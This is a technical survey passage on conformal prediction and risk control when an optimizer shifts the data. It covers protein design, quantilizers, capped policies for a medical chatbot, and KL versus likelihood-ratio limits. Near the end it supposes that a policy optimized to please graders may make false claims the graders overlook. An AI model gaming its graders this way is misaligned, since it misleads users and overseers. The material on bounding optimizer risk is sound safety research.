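*Online Selective Conformal Prediction with Asymmetric Rules* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) replaces swaps with reorderings of the whole data set. The method draws random reorderings of the past cases and the new one, and keeps those under which the rule would have selected whichever case came last. It then compares the new case's score with the scores of the cases that these reorderings put last. This gives selection-conditional coverage for any selection rule and any number of reorderings, and reduces to JOMI when order doesn't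 matter. Earlier methods for sequential data allowed only a narrow class of rules and sometimes output infinitely long intervals. On a drug discovery data set, the new method achieved its target coverage under every rule tested and gave finite sets even when only a handful of labelled cases were available.

The whole sequence must still be exchangeable. The rule may determine whether the current molecule is selected, but it must not influence which molecule arrives next.

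### Candidates from the same source

JOMI has a similar limit because it requires exchangeability. Randomly dividing a library of molecules into calibration data and a pool meets this requirement, but it can fail in ordinary use. If a language model writes 100 responses to one prompt and a scoring function picks the best, the other 99 responses reveal the prompt, and given those responses, the winner is not exchangeable with calibration responses to other prompts. A developer can avoid this by treating each prompt as one case, running the same best-of-100 selection on many calibration prompts and labelling only the winners. Coverage then holds on average over prompts.

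Such regrouping doesn't help when an optimizer constructs new candidates, as a program does when it keeps modifying the best molecule found so far. If its molecules score higher than everything in the calibration data, the reference set is empty and JOMI outputs the trivial set. A new kind of molecule with scores in the usual range is more dangerous. The reference set may then contain hundreds of ordinary molecules, and the resulting interval looks as informative as any other. But the errors on ordinary molecules need not resemble the errors on the new kind, and the theorem doesn't apply.

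## Coverage for inputs the optimizer generates

An optimizer may construct candidates unlike anything in the calibration data. But whoever runs the optimizer often knows the probability that it proposes each candidate. Comparing that probability with the candidate's probability under the calibration distribution shows how far the optimizer has moved from that distribution, and the prediction sets can widen accordingly.

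*Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) developed this approach for protein design. An engineer measures the fitness of n proteins, such as how brightly they glow, and fits a model to propose a new protein with higher fitness. The data arise in three steps.

1. The n training proteins are independent draws from one distribution, and the engineer measures each of them.
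2. The measured data determine a new distribution over proteins, the design distribution.
3. The new protein is a draw from the design distribution. Its fitness depends on its sequence in the same way as before.

This is feedback covariate shift, because the design distribution depends on the measured outcomes. If a measurement error makes one protein look brighter than it is, the model overestimates the brightness of similar proteins, and the design distribution then gives them more probability.

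### Weighting the calibration errors

The simplest version of the method splits the data, as split conformal prediction does. Once the model is fixed, the design distribution is fixed too, and the new protein is independent of the calibration proteins. This is then ordinary covariate shift, for which Tibshirani and colleagues had already found a solution.

Let v(x) be the likelihood ratio of sequence x under the design distribution. Each calibration error gets the likelihood ratio of its protein as a weight. The threshold for a new protein x is the smallest calibration error q for which

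total weight of errors up to q ≥ (1−α) × (total weight of all n errors + v(x)).

If every ratio is 1, this is the usual conformal rule.

Suppose nine calibration proteins have errors of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and α = 0.2. The usual rule sets the threshold at the eighth smallest error, 0.8. Now suppose the ratio is 2 for the three proteins with the largest errors, 0.5 for the other six, and 2 for the new protein. The total weight is 11, and the errors up to the threshold must have at least 80% of this, or 8.8. Errors up to 0.8 have a weight of 7 and errors up to 0.9 have a weight of 9, so the threshold rises to 0.9. If the new protein's ratio were 3, the required weight would be 9.6. The nine errors have a total weight of only 9, so the threshold would be infinite.

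An engineer with only a few hundred measurements may want to use all of them for both fitting and calibration. The full version of the method allows this by testing each candidate value y for the new protein's fitness.

1. Add the new protein to the data with fitness y.
2. Leave out each of the n+1 proteins in turn, refit the model to the other n, and compute the error on the protein left out.
3. Find the design distribution that this refitted model would have produced. The weight of the left-out protein is its probability under that distribution, divided by its probability under the training distribution.
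4. Include y in the prediction set if the new protein's error is at most the weighted (1−α)-quantile of all n+1 errors.

The weights of the training proteins depend on y because the new protein is part of the data used to refit the model. A high y would make the model favor similar sequences, raising their weights. In general, the method must fit n+1 new models for every candidate y. For ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large coefficients, n+1 fits are enough for all candidates because the predictions are linear in y.

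### The theorem and its conditions

Fannjiang and colleagues prove that this set contains the true fitness with probability at least 1−α, for any model and any error score that does not depend on the order of the data.

To see why, suppose someone shuffles the n+1 proteins, with their true fitness values, and hides which one the model designed. If it was protein i, then the other n came from the training distribution, and i came from the design distribution that those n produce. Drawing i from that distribution instead of the training distribution changes only the probability of its sequence, which is multiplied by i's likelihood ratio. The probability that i is the designed protein is therefore proportional to this ratio. The designed protein's error is a random draw from the n+1 errors with these weights, so it is at most their weighted (1−α)-quantile with probability at least 1−α.

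The relation between sequence and fitness contributes the same factor whichever protein was the designed one, so the factor cancels. The engineer doesn't need to know the relation, but it must not change. If the laboratory switched measuring instruments after the first batch, the theorem would no longer apply.

The engineer needs to know the likelihood ratios, which is often realistic in protein design. Training sequences frequently come from random mutations with known probabilities, and some design procedures sample from a distribution with an explicit formula. Other procedures modify a sequence step by step and have no such formula, but the engineer can simulate them as often as needed to estimate the distribution.

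The design distribution must also give zero probability to any region where the training distribution has none. Otherwise the ratio is infinite there.

The ratio must describe the protein that the engineer finally makes. If the engineer draws 1,000 designs and makes only the one with the highest prediction, the ratio for that protein can be up to 1,000 times as large as for a single draw. The engineer must also fix the strength of the optimization in advance, because choosing it from the same data adds another selection step.

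### When the set becomes trivial

The new input's normalised weight is its share of the total weight, v(x) divided by the sum of all n+1 weights. If this share exceeds α, the calibration errors together have less than 1−α of the weight, and the set is trivial. This happens when

v(x) > α/(1−α) × total weight of the calibration errors.

With n = 1,000, α = 0.05 and calibration weights that average 1, the limit is 1,000/19, or about 53. If the optimizer is more than about 53 times as likely to propose an input as the calibration source is to produce it, the method gives no information about that input.

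An optimizer reaches this limit quickly. Suppose predictions are normally distributed over the calibration source, and the optimizer multiplies each input's probability by a factor proportional to e^(λ × prediction), with predictions measured in standard deviations. This raises the average prediction by λ standard deviations. The likelihood ratio at an input with the new average prediction is e^(λ²/2).

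| Rise in average prediction (λ) | Ratio at a typical proposal | Share of trivial sets (n = 1,000, α = 0.05) | Calibration examples needed for a typical proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.03% | about 30 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 16% | 140 |
| 3 | 90 | 57% | 1,700 |
| 4 | 2,981 | 84% | 57,000 |

These figures assume that the calibration weights average exactly 1. In the last two rows, much of the weight belongs to inputs too rare to appear among 1,000 examples, so the average is usually below 1 and even more sets are trivial.

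The informative sets also become less reliable, because trivial sets never miss. If 84% of sets are trivial, an overall miss rate of 5% permits a miss rate of 31% among the rest.

The ratio is easy to compute for language models, because they assign a probability to every text they could write. But it can be very large. A ratio of about 22,000, as in the earlier reinforcement learning example, would require about 420,000 labelled examples at α = 0.05.

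A program that always outputs the highest-scoring input is the extreme case. In a continuous space, that input's likelihood ratio is infinite, so the theorem doesn't apply. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, by Drew Prinster, Samuel Stanton and colleagues, points out that one can still assign all of the weight to the new input. The prediction set then contains every possible label, so coverage holds but tells us nothing about the true label.

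In a finite space, the likelihood ratio used to weight calibration examples exists but helps little. With separate calibration data, only examples that match the sequence the optimizer picks have nonzero weight. If the source produces 8,192 sequences with equal probability, collecting the 19 matching examples needed at α = 0.05 takes about 156,000 calibration examples on average.

### Designed proteins

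Fannjiang and colleagues tested the full version on a data set of all 8,192 combinations of 13 differences between two fluorescent proteins. Because every sequence had a measured brightness, they could check the prediction set for any design. They trained ridge regression on 96, 192 or 384 random sequences, then drew one new protein with probability proportional to e^(λ × predicted brightness). They repeated this 2,000 times for each setting, with a coverage target of 90%.

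Most random sequences had a brightness below 0.5. With λ at 4 or more, many designed proteins reached about 1.5, so the optimization worked. Coverage for blue fluorescence stayed close to the target and never exceeded 92.4%. The intervals widened as λ grew and narrowed with more training data. For λ = 4 with 96 training proteins, and for λ = 6 with 96 or 192, many intervals were finite but contained the entire range of brightness in the data set, so they gave the engineer almost no information.

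Stronger optimization can therefore make an assured improvement less likely. For red fluorescence, predicted brightness kept rising with λ, but above λ = 2, designs became less likely to have an interval entirely above the true brightness of one of the parent proteins. For blue fluorescence, where the intervals widened more slowly, this probability kept rising up to λ = 6.

A second experiment had far more data and defined fitness as the ability of a virus's protein shell to package its genetic material. Gene therapies use this virus to carry DNA into cells. The experiment used about 7.5 million labelled sequences to train a neural network and 10,000 others for calibration. The design distribution chose each of 21 DNA letters independently, so its likelihood ratio was a product of 21 factors.

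Coverage was very close to 90% at every λ from 1 to 7. The share of infinite sets was near zero up to λ = 4, then rose to more than 17% at λ = 7. With 10,000 calibration examples and α = 0.1, the limit for the ratio is about 1,100 if the calibration weights average 1. A design distribution that always produced the same sequence would have a ratio of 2³⁵, or about 34 billion. So even 10,000 examples support only mild optimization compared with a full search for the best sequence.

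### Large ratios and estimated ratios

Large weights make the threshold less stable even before the sets become trivial, because the threshold depends on the few calibration examples with most of the weight. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) studies the coverage that results from one particular calibration set. If ratios can be as large as B, the threshold is, in the worst case, about as reliable as an unweighted one based on n/B examples.

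The loss is smaller when only a few new inputs have large ratios. In one of the paper's examples, a subgroup with a ratio of about 21 makes up 0.05% of the calibration source and about 1% of new inputs. At α = 0.05, the loss depends mainly on the average ratio among the 5% of new inputs with the highest ratios. That average is only 5.2, so the effective number of examples is closer to n/5 than to n/21.

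This improvement does not apply to an optimizer that draws only from the top hundredth of inputs, because every input it proposes has a ratio of 100. With 10,000 calibration examples, only the about 100 in the top hundredth have any weight. Pournaderi also proves a lower bound, implying that in this case no other way of setting the threshold can do much better for every distribution of errors.

All of this assumes exact ratios. With estimated ratios, average coverage can fall by up to half the mean absolute error of the estimate, a result that Pournaderi attributes to Lihua Lei and Emmanuel Candès. If an estimate overlooks a region containing half of the optimizer's proposals, then under this bound, coverage could drop by as much as 50 percentage points. In such a region, an estimate that is too low produces narrow sets where the exact ratio would produce wide or trivial ones.

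*Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) caps the ratio to make estimation more stable. It estimates how much weight the cap removes and raises the coverage target by about that amount. In one of its examples, calibration inputs are spread evenly over a cube, and a small fraction of new inputs comes from a tiny box in one corner. If the cube has six dimensions, the box is a tenth as wide as the cube, and 5% of new inputs come from the box, the ratio inside the box is about 50,000. Capping it at 20 removes nearly 5% of the weight, so a coverage target of 90% rises to about 95%.

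The cap works here because so few new inputs come from the box. If an optimizer always picked inputs from the box, the same cap would remove over 99.9% of the weight. The corrected target would then exceed 100%, and the method could output only trivial sets.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) presents a less optimistic view than Fannjiang and colleagues of whether the ratios can be known. It attributes the limited practical use of conformal methods under distribution shift to the difficulty of evaluating such quantities in high-dimensional spaces, such as those in biological sequence design.

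### Many rounds of optimization

Laboratories often measure the designed protein, add it to the data, refit the model and design another. Each new protein then depends on the earlier ones, so the order of the data matters. Prinster and colleagues call this multistep feedback covariate shift and extend the weights to cover it.

The weight of a case is again the probability that it was the newest one, given the data without their order. This equals the sum of the probabilities of all orderings that put the case last, divided by the sum over all orderings. The relation between inputs and outcomes cancels as before. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) writes out what remains, a product of the probabilities that the user's own procedure would have chosen each input in turn. A laboratory can calculate these probabilities if it knows its sampling rule for every round.

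The same argument gives coverage of at least 1−α for any joint distribution of the data that has a density, hence the phrase "any data distribution" in the title of the paper by Prinster and colleagues. But the weights are computed from that distribution, so each distribution requires its own prediction sets, and a user who doesn't know the relevant probabilities can't construct them. This result is compatible with the impossibility theorem, which concerns a single method that must give coverage at every input without knowing the distribution. The two results also agree in the limit, since an optimizer confined to a region of probability ε has a ratio of 1/ε there, and for any fixed amount of calibration data, the weighted set becomes trivial once ε is small enough.

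Exact weights are rarely feasible to compute, because the calculation covers every ordering of the cases, and twenty cases have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings. The calculation is shorter if the initial cases are independent draws and each model ignores the order of its training data, but it still grows quickly with each round. With 32 initial cases, it has about 52 million terms in the fifth round and 5 × 10¹⁵ in the tenth.

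Prinster and colleagues therefore keep only the factors for the most recent d rounds. With d = 1 this is essentially the one-round method. In a test that started with 16 calibration examples, computing the weights took about 1.6 milliseconds for d = 3 and 14 seconds for d = 6. The theorem covers only the exact weights, so the evidence for the approximation comes from experiments.

The first of these repeated the fluorescent protein task over five rounds, starting with 32 measured proteins and using λ = 8. With d = 2, coverage stayed above the 90% target in every round, while the one-round method's coverage fell below it in rounds two to four. With a neural network and ten rounds, d = 3 and d = 4 were enough to maintain coverage, but some intervals were infinite. Starting with more data tended to reduce the coverage of the simpler methods. The paper suggests that extra data can increase the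 shift because a better model may propose more extreme proteins.

They also tested active learning, in which a model requests labels for the inputs where it is most uncertain. The model started with 64 training examples and 16 calibration examples and made 70 requests on each of four data sets, which covered aircraft noise, crime, medical spending and blog comments. With d = 3, coverage stayed at the 90% target throughout. It fell below the target for unweighted sets, for the one-round method, and for a method that adjusts its threshold after each step based on whether the set contained the true label.

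With only 16 calibration examples and α = 0.1, a set is trivial as soon as the new input's weight exceeds about 1.8 times the average calibration weight. Prinster and colleagues avoided this by capping, before each request, how strongly the model could prefer any input. They used the highest cap that kept the new input's one-round weight below α. The cap eliminated infinite intervals on all four data sets without loss of coverage. The model sometimes improved more slowly at first, but the cap loosened as labelled data accumulated, and on most of the data sets its long-run accuracy was about the same as without the cap.

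## Limiting the optimizer to bound the risk of its actions

Weighted prediction sets widen as the optimizer moves away from the calibration data, and beyond a certain likelihood ratio they become trivial. A developer can instead choose an acceptable level of risk and restrict the optimizer so that its actions stay within it. Risk here means the expected value of a bounded loss, such as the probability that an action violates a safety constraint. The developer starts with a trusted policy, a rule for choosing actions that is already safe enough, and limits how much more likely the optimizer can make any action than it is under that policy.

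### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, proposed the quantilizer as an alternative to AI systems that always take the highest-scoring action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the idea. A quantilizer needs a trusted probability distribution over actions, such as how likely a human is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q, which is the best 1% when q = 0.01.

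A quantilizer samples from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution over actions, ranked by expected utility. This multiplies the probability of each of those actions by 1/q and rules out all others. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so for any non-negative cost, the expected cost is at most 1/q times what it would be under the trusted distribution. The bound also applies to costs that nobody thought to include in the utility function.

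Suppose one in 10,000 of a firm's trading plans would crash the market, and a program scores plans by expected profit alone. In the worst case, the plans that would crash the market score highest. If scores are normally distributed, the trade-off is as follows.

| Fraction sampled (q) | Worst-case probability of a crash | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no optimization) | 0.01% | 0 |
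| 0.1 | 0.1% | 1.75 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 2.67 |
| 0.001 | 10% | 3.37 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 3.96 |

Each further tenfold increase in worst-case risk improves the score by less than the one before. If crashes are independent of the score, their probability stays at 0.01% for every q.

Taylor showed that no other strategy with the same cost bound achieves higher expected utility. The bound must hold for every cost function, including one that assigns 1 to a single action and 0 to all others, so no action's probability may rise by more than a factor of 1/q. A quantilizer is the best policy under that limit because it gives the highest-scoring actions their maximum probability until the total reaches 1. Best-of-N sampling, whose likelihood ratio is at most N, has the same cost bound as a quantilizer with q = 1/N.

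MIRI also discusses whether an AI system that doesn't maximize might build one that does. If an action drawn from the trusted distribution has a one in a million chance of building a maximizer, an action chosen by a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one in 10,000 chance.

The bound weakens quickly when the system makes many decisions. Suppose the market crashes only if a trader picks from the most aggressive tenth of trades on ten days in a row. A human who chooses independently each day does this with probability 10⁻¹⁰. If aggressive trades score highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does it every time, so the daily ratios of 10 multiply to 10¹⁰. Choosing among complete ten-day plans would keep the overall ratio at 10, but the system would have to commit to a plan in advance. Taylor found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high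 or very low expected utility.

The factor 1/q also means that the trusted distribution's risk must be below 0.05% to keep the optimizer's risk below 5% when q = 0.01. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 6,000 trials without a violation. But 1/q is the worst-case factor, and data on which trusted actions caused violations may show that a particular optimizer raises the risk by much less.

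### Capping an optimized policy

*Conformal Policy Control* uses such data to set the limit. The developer has a safe policy π₀, a record of its actions and their losses, and an optimized policy π whose risk is unknown. For a cap β, the capped policy gives each action a a probability proportional to

min(π(a), β × π₀(a)).

If β is below every likelihood ratio π(a)/π₀(a), the second term is always smaller, so the result is the safe policy. If β is above every ratio, the result is the optimized policy.

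Suppose a medical chatbot can give a brief, a sourced or a speculative answer. Brief answers contain a false claim 5% of the time, sourced answers never do, and speculative ones do 20% of the time. The safe policy gives a brief answer with probability 90%, a sourced one with probability 9% and a speculative one with probability 1%. For a policy optimized for user ratings, these probabilities are 10%, 30% and 60%.

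| Cap (β) | Brief | Sourced | Speculative | Largest likelihood ratio | True risk | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (safe policy) | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1 | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| 1 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 5 | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 20 | 5.0% | 6.9% |
| 60 (optimized policy) | 10% | 30% | 60% | 60 | 12.5% | 17.5% |

The largest ratio can exceed β because the capped values add up to less than 1 and must be scaled up. At β = 10 they add up to 0.5, so the scaling doubles every ratio.

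The chatbot can use rejection sampling to follow the capped policy without retraining. It drafts an answer with the optimized policy and keeps the draft with probability min(1, β × π₀(a)/π(a)). Otherwise it tries again. At β = 10 it keeps every brief or sourced draft and one in six speculative ones, which takes an average of two drafts per answer. At β = 0.1 it would need an average of ten, so drafting with the safe policy takes fewer drafts when the cap is tight. The procedure doesn't require computing the scaling factor, which is infeasible for long texts.

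### The worst case for the next action

To estimate the risk at a given cap, the method weights each recorded loss by how much more likely the capped policy makes that action. The protein engineer in the previous section could compute a weight for a design that already existed, but here the developer must choose the cap before the next action exists. The method therefore assumes that the next action has the largest possible weight, w_max, and the worst possible loss, B. The estimated risk is

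(Σ wᵢ × lossᵢ + w_max × B) / (Σ wᵢ + w_max).

The estimates in the table assume 1,000 recorded answers, of which 900 are brief, 90 sourced and 10 speculative. False claims appear in 45 of the brief answers and two of the speculative ones. At β = 10, each speculative answer has a weight of 20 and each brief one a weight of about 0.22. The recorded violations have a total weight of 50, and the assumed violation by the next answer adds 20. The estimate is 70/1,020, or 6.9%.

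The search starts at the tightest cap and loosens it until the estimated risk would exceed the target α. For α = 6%, it stops at β ≈ 8.1. The chatbot then gives speculative answers 17% of the time, and its true risk is 4.4%.

Even if the record contains no violations, the assumed violation still limits how far the optimizer can move from the safe policy. For losses between 0 and 1, w_max can't exceed the ratio beyond which weighted prediction sets become trivial, which is about 53 in the earlier example with 1,000 calibration examples and α = 0.05. This limit offers some protection against harms too rare to appear in the record. If the safe policy causes a harm once in 1,000 actions, a policy with ratios of at most 53 causes it at most 5.3% of the time.

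### When the most aggressive policy looks safe

A simpler procedure would estimate the risk of every candidate policy and deploy the most aggressive one whose estimate is below α. This has the same bias as the optimizer's curse, because an unsafe policy can pass if its estimate happens to be too low. Suppose α is 5%, ten candidates each have a true risk of 6%, and the estimates have a standard error of one percentage point. Each candidate then has a 16% chance of looking safe. If the errors are independent, there is an 82% chance that at least one looks safe and the developer deploys an unsafe policy.

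Prediction sets that are valid for each candidate separately don't solve this, because using them to choose a candidate is itself a selection step.

Conformal policy control accepts a cap only if every tighter cap has also passed, so one lucky estimate at a loose cap is not enough. The proof compares this rule with a hypothetical one that also uses the next action and its loss.

1. Pool the recorded actions and the next one, and disregard their order. The imaginary rule picks the loosest cap such that the weighted average loss over the pool is at most α there and at every tighter cap. Its choice is the same whichever action came last, so its risk is at most α.
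2. The real method assumes the worst about the next action, so its cap is never looser than the imaginary rule's.
3. The real cap depends slightly on which action is missing from the record. The theorem adds a term for this dependence.

Step 2 does not complete the proof, because tightening the cap can raise the risk. Tightening the chatbot's cap from 1 to 0.1 raises its true risk from 3.5% to 4.7%, as brief answers replace sourced ones. Earlier work on conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction to other losses, relies on an assumption that rules this out and would make step 2 sufficient.

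The theorem bounds the expected loss by

α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where ε is the average relative change in the chosen cap when one recorded example replaces another. If α = 5%, B = 1 and the cap moves by 1% on average, the bound is 5.95%. A developer who wants to promise 5% must therefore aim somewhat lower.

The paper proves a similar bound for a method it calls generalized conformal risk control, in which the developer tunes a setting that affects the loss directly, such as a threshold for removing doubtful claims. The bound is α + Kε, where K measures how fast the loss can change with the setting and ε is now the average absolute change in the setting. A counterexample with three cases, a target of 10 and a maximum loss of 15 shows that some condition of this kind is necessary.

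| | Setting 1 (most aggressive) | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 4 (safest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 15 | 7.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 2 | 7.5 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 3 | 7.5 | 0 | 15 | 0 |

If case 1 is new, the losses of the other two cases and an assumed loss of 15 average exactly 10 at each of the first three settings. The method picks setting 1, where case 1 has a loss of 15. It picks setting 2 if case 2 is new and setting 3 if case 3 is new, and the new case again has a loss of 15. The expected loss is therefore 15, even though every safer setting passed the test each time.

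For a policy cap, the required smoothness is a property of the policy, which the developer controls. Changing β by 1% never changes an action's probability by more than about 1%. When the setting affects the loss directly, K depends on losses that the developer may know little about.

### Experiments with capped policies

*Conformal Policy Control* reports three main experiments and a smaller comparison with a standard method for constrained optimization.

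| Task | Violation | Target risk | Achieved risk | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical question answering | False claims among those kept | A range of levels | At or below target at every level | Kept at least as many true claims as two earlier methods, often many more |
| Active learning on three data sets | Requesting an infeasible record | 20% | On target | Prediction error fell, in some cases below that of the uncapped policy |
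| Biomolecular sequence design | Proposing an infeasible sequence | A range of levels | Controlled (over 80% without a cap) | Slightly better than without a cap for some targets above 60% |
| Two-variable optimization | Testing an infeasible point | 40% | Below target | Similar to or better than the uncapped method |

The medical experiment used generalized conformal risk control to filter claims in answers by GPT-3.5-Turbo. A stricter threshold can remove a true claim and leave a false one, so the share of false claims doesn't always fall as the threshold rises. The share in a single answer also jumps whenever the threshold passes one of its claims. K can therefore be very large and the theorem's guarantee may be weak here, so the experiment is the better evidence.

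The other experiments tested the policy cap. In the design task, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols, and a synthetic function that imitates biomolecular design problems scored them. Developers repeatedly retrain such a model on its own best results, and without a cap, most of its proposals soon became infeasible. The capped versions probably did better because they wasted fewer evaluations. But a target above 60% sets how many wasted tests are tolerable, and success at that level is little evidence that the method works for harms that must stay below 1%.

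The theorem also requires exact weights, which are rarely feasible to compute over many rounds. The implementation instead treats all past data as draws from a mixture of the earlier policies. It estimates w_max from a sample of proposed actions, so it can miss a rare action with a larger weight.

### A bound for every candidate at once

The guarantee so far bounds only the average risk over calibration sets. With α = 5%, a procedure could satisfy it while deploying a policy with 50% risk after one calibration set in ten and a harmless policy otherwise. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) aims instead for a risk of at most α with probability at least 1−δ in every round of learning.

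Their method considers a finite list of candidate policies and finds a safety margin that works for all of them together.

1. Estimate the risk of each candidate from weighted past data, including a worst-case term for the next action.
2. Consider the largest amount by which any candidate's true risk exceeds its estimate. Find a margin that this amount exceeds with probability at most δ.
3. Keep the candidates whose estimate plus the margin is at most α, and deploy any of them. If none remain, use the safe policy.

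With the correct margin, the probability that any unsafe candidate passes is at most δ. The optimizer can therefore choose any candidate that passes, even the one with the lowest estimate or the highest reward, but the margin must be wider than for a single candidate. If each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of one percentage point and δ = 10%, the margin is 1.28 points for one candidate and 2.31 points for ten candidates with independent errors. Candidates that resemble each other have similar errors, so the margin can be smaller.

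The correct margin is unknown, so Guo and colleagues estimate it by simulation. They multiply each example's contribution to the estimation error by a random number from a normal distribution, add up the results for every candidate and record the largest total. They repeat this many times and use the distribution of the largest totals to set the margin. They prove that the failure probability is at most δ in the limit of infinite data if the list of candidates is fixed, every action keeps some minimum probability and the policies that collect the data converge. The theorem does not give the number of examples needed for the guarantee to hold.

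To approximate the weights, they build a table of the probability that each past policy gives to each action. They rescale its rows and columns in turn until each sums to 1. The last row gives the weights for the new policy. In their tests, the approximation errors were small.

The method had the lowest risk of those compared on three tasks: diagnosing breast cancer, picking stocks and answering safety questions. Its risk stayed within the limit as often as intended. For cancer diagnosis, the limit was a 4% rate of missed cases with δ = 10%, and learning started from only 50 examples. The safety-question test used a language model, but its sequence of policies was fixed in advance, so it didn't test feedback from the model's own data. On the medical claims, generalized conformal risk control kept the share of false claims near the target on average, but the share exceeded the target too often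 to meet the high-probability standard.

Neither type of guarantee implies the other at the same α. If the risk is at most 5% with probability 90%, the expected risk can still reach 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%, because every action could be a violation in the remaining 10% of cases. A guarantee in expectation does imply one with high probability, by Markov's inequality, if the expected risk is held to a lower target. For example, an expected risk of at most 0.5% implies that the risk exceeds 5% with probability at most 10%. This holds at finite sample sizes, but the lower target forces the optimizer to be much more cautious.

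### Capping the ratio or the KL divergence

Developers of language models more often limit the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Capping the ratio at R limits the KL divergence to ln R. But limiting the KL divergence does not cap the ratio, because the average can stay small even when a few actions have very large ratios.

Suppose a harmful event has probability p under the safe policy and s under the new one. Looking only at whether the event occurs can't increase the KL divergence, so

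KL ≥ s ln(s/p) + (1−s) ln((1−s)/(1−p)).

The terms s ln s and (1−s) ln(1−s) add up to at least −ln 2, and −(1−s) ln(1−p) is never negative. Therefore KL ≥ s ln(1/p) − ln 2, which rearranges to

s ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

For KL = 5 and p = 10⁻⁶, this gives 41%. The table compares a KL limit of 5 with a ratio cap of e⁵, or about 148. The KL column uses the first inequality, which is slightly tighter.

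| Probability under the safe policy | Largest probability with a ratio cap of 148 | Largest probability with a KL limit of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 14.8% | 80% |
| One in a million | 0.015% | 41% |
| One in a billion | 0.000015% | 27% |
| One in a trillion | 0.000000015% | 20% |

With a ratio cap, making an event a thousand times rarer under the safe policy reduces its worst-case probability under the optimizer by the same factor. This hardly helps under a KL limit, where even a limit of 0.1 allows an event with a one-in-a-million chance under the safe policy to reach about 1.2% under the optimizer.

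An optimizer reaches the figures in the last column if its score rewards only the harmful event. Most optimizers use part of their divergence on harmless changes, so the event is usually less likely than these figures, but the KL limit doesn't guarantee this. The limit also leaves w_max unbounded, so calibration data can't be used to determine how much risk a given limit allows without some further restriction on the policy.

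### What a cap requires

Any existing policy can serve as the safe one if its risk is at most α, but showing this takes data. Even at the tightest cap, the test counts the next action as a violation. For a loss of 0 or 1, the safe policy can therefore pass only if n is at least 1/α − 1, the same minimum as for conformal prediction, and at that minimum the record must contain no violations. If the safe policy fails the test, the method uses it anyway and relies entirely on the assumption that it is safe.

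The mix of situations and the effect of an action must also stay the same between calibration and deployment. This condition fails if attackers change their questions once the chatbot is in use, or if earlier actions alter later situations. *Conformal Policy Control* suggests monitoring for such changes and recalibrating.

Losses must be observable and have a known maximum. If graders overlook a certain kind of false claim, the estimated risk leaves it out, and a policy optimized to please graders may make such claims more often. The quantilizer bound still covers these claims. If the safe policy makes them in 0.1% of answers and no ratio exceeds 20, the capped policy makes them in at most 2%. A developer can use this bound only with an independent reason to believe the 0.1% figure.

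Actions that the safe policy never takes remain forbidden at every cap, since β × 0 = 0. This rules out any benefit from new actions, but it also prevents harms that data from the safe policy may not reveal. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from control theory. A vehicle must stay to the right of a boundary. Its model predicts that a positive command moves it right, but a positive command actually moves it left. During calibration, the vehicle receives only negative commands, which happen to move it away from the boundary, so every run is safe. Conformal prediction turns the model's errors on these runs into a safety margin. A controller that relies on the model being accurate to within this margin then issues a positive command at the boundary and drives the vehicle across it.

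In this example, a larger margin makes the controller push harder in the wrong direction, and at the boundary the model's error is always at least twice the margin. A ratio cap would have blocked the positive command because the calibration policy never issued one. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues instead update the controller in stages, collect new data at each stage and allow for how much the model's error may grow with each update.

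A developer can allow new actions by mixing them into the safe policy with a small probability. If 0.1% of actions are new, they add at most 0.1 percentage points to the probability of a violation, and the developer gradually learns from the record how risky they are. With a ratio cap of 50, a later policy could then take new actions up to 5% of the time.

The cap must be the last step before an action, because sending the best of ten capped drafts could raise the likelihood ratio by another factor of ten. Even when the cap comes last, the guarantee is only an average over situations, so all of the chatbot's false claims could concern the same drug.

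## Coverage for the outcome of the chosen action

A cap on the policy limits the average risk of its actions. A decision maker could instead compute prediction sets for the possible outcomes and choose the action that looks best given them. Whether the sets are still valid for that action's outcome depends mainly on whether the action influences the outcome.

### The best worst case over a prediction set

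Suppose first that the action doesn't affect the outcome. For example, a doctor who chooses a treatment after seeing a chest X-ray can't change which disease the patient already has. A known utility function u(a, y) gives the value of taking action a (the treatment) when the outcome is y (the disease).

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, study decision makers who want a minimum utility they can rely on. If a(X) is the action chosen for input X, a utility certificate is a number ν(X) such that

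P(u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)) ≥ 1−α.

Any prediction set with marginal coverage provides a utility certificate through the max-min rule. This rule selects the action whose lowest utility over all outcomes in the set is highest, and that lowest utility is the certificate.

The table shows the losses for a chest X-ray task. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (Wang and Dobriban, 2026) derives them from the utilities of Kiyani and colleagues. For losses, the certificate is a maximum instead of a minimum.

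| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Pneumonia | 10 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| COVID-19 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Lung opacity | 9 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

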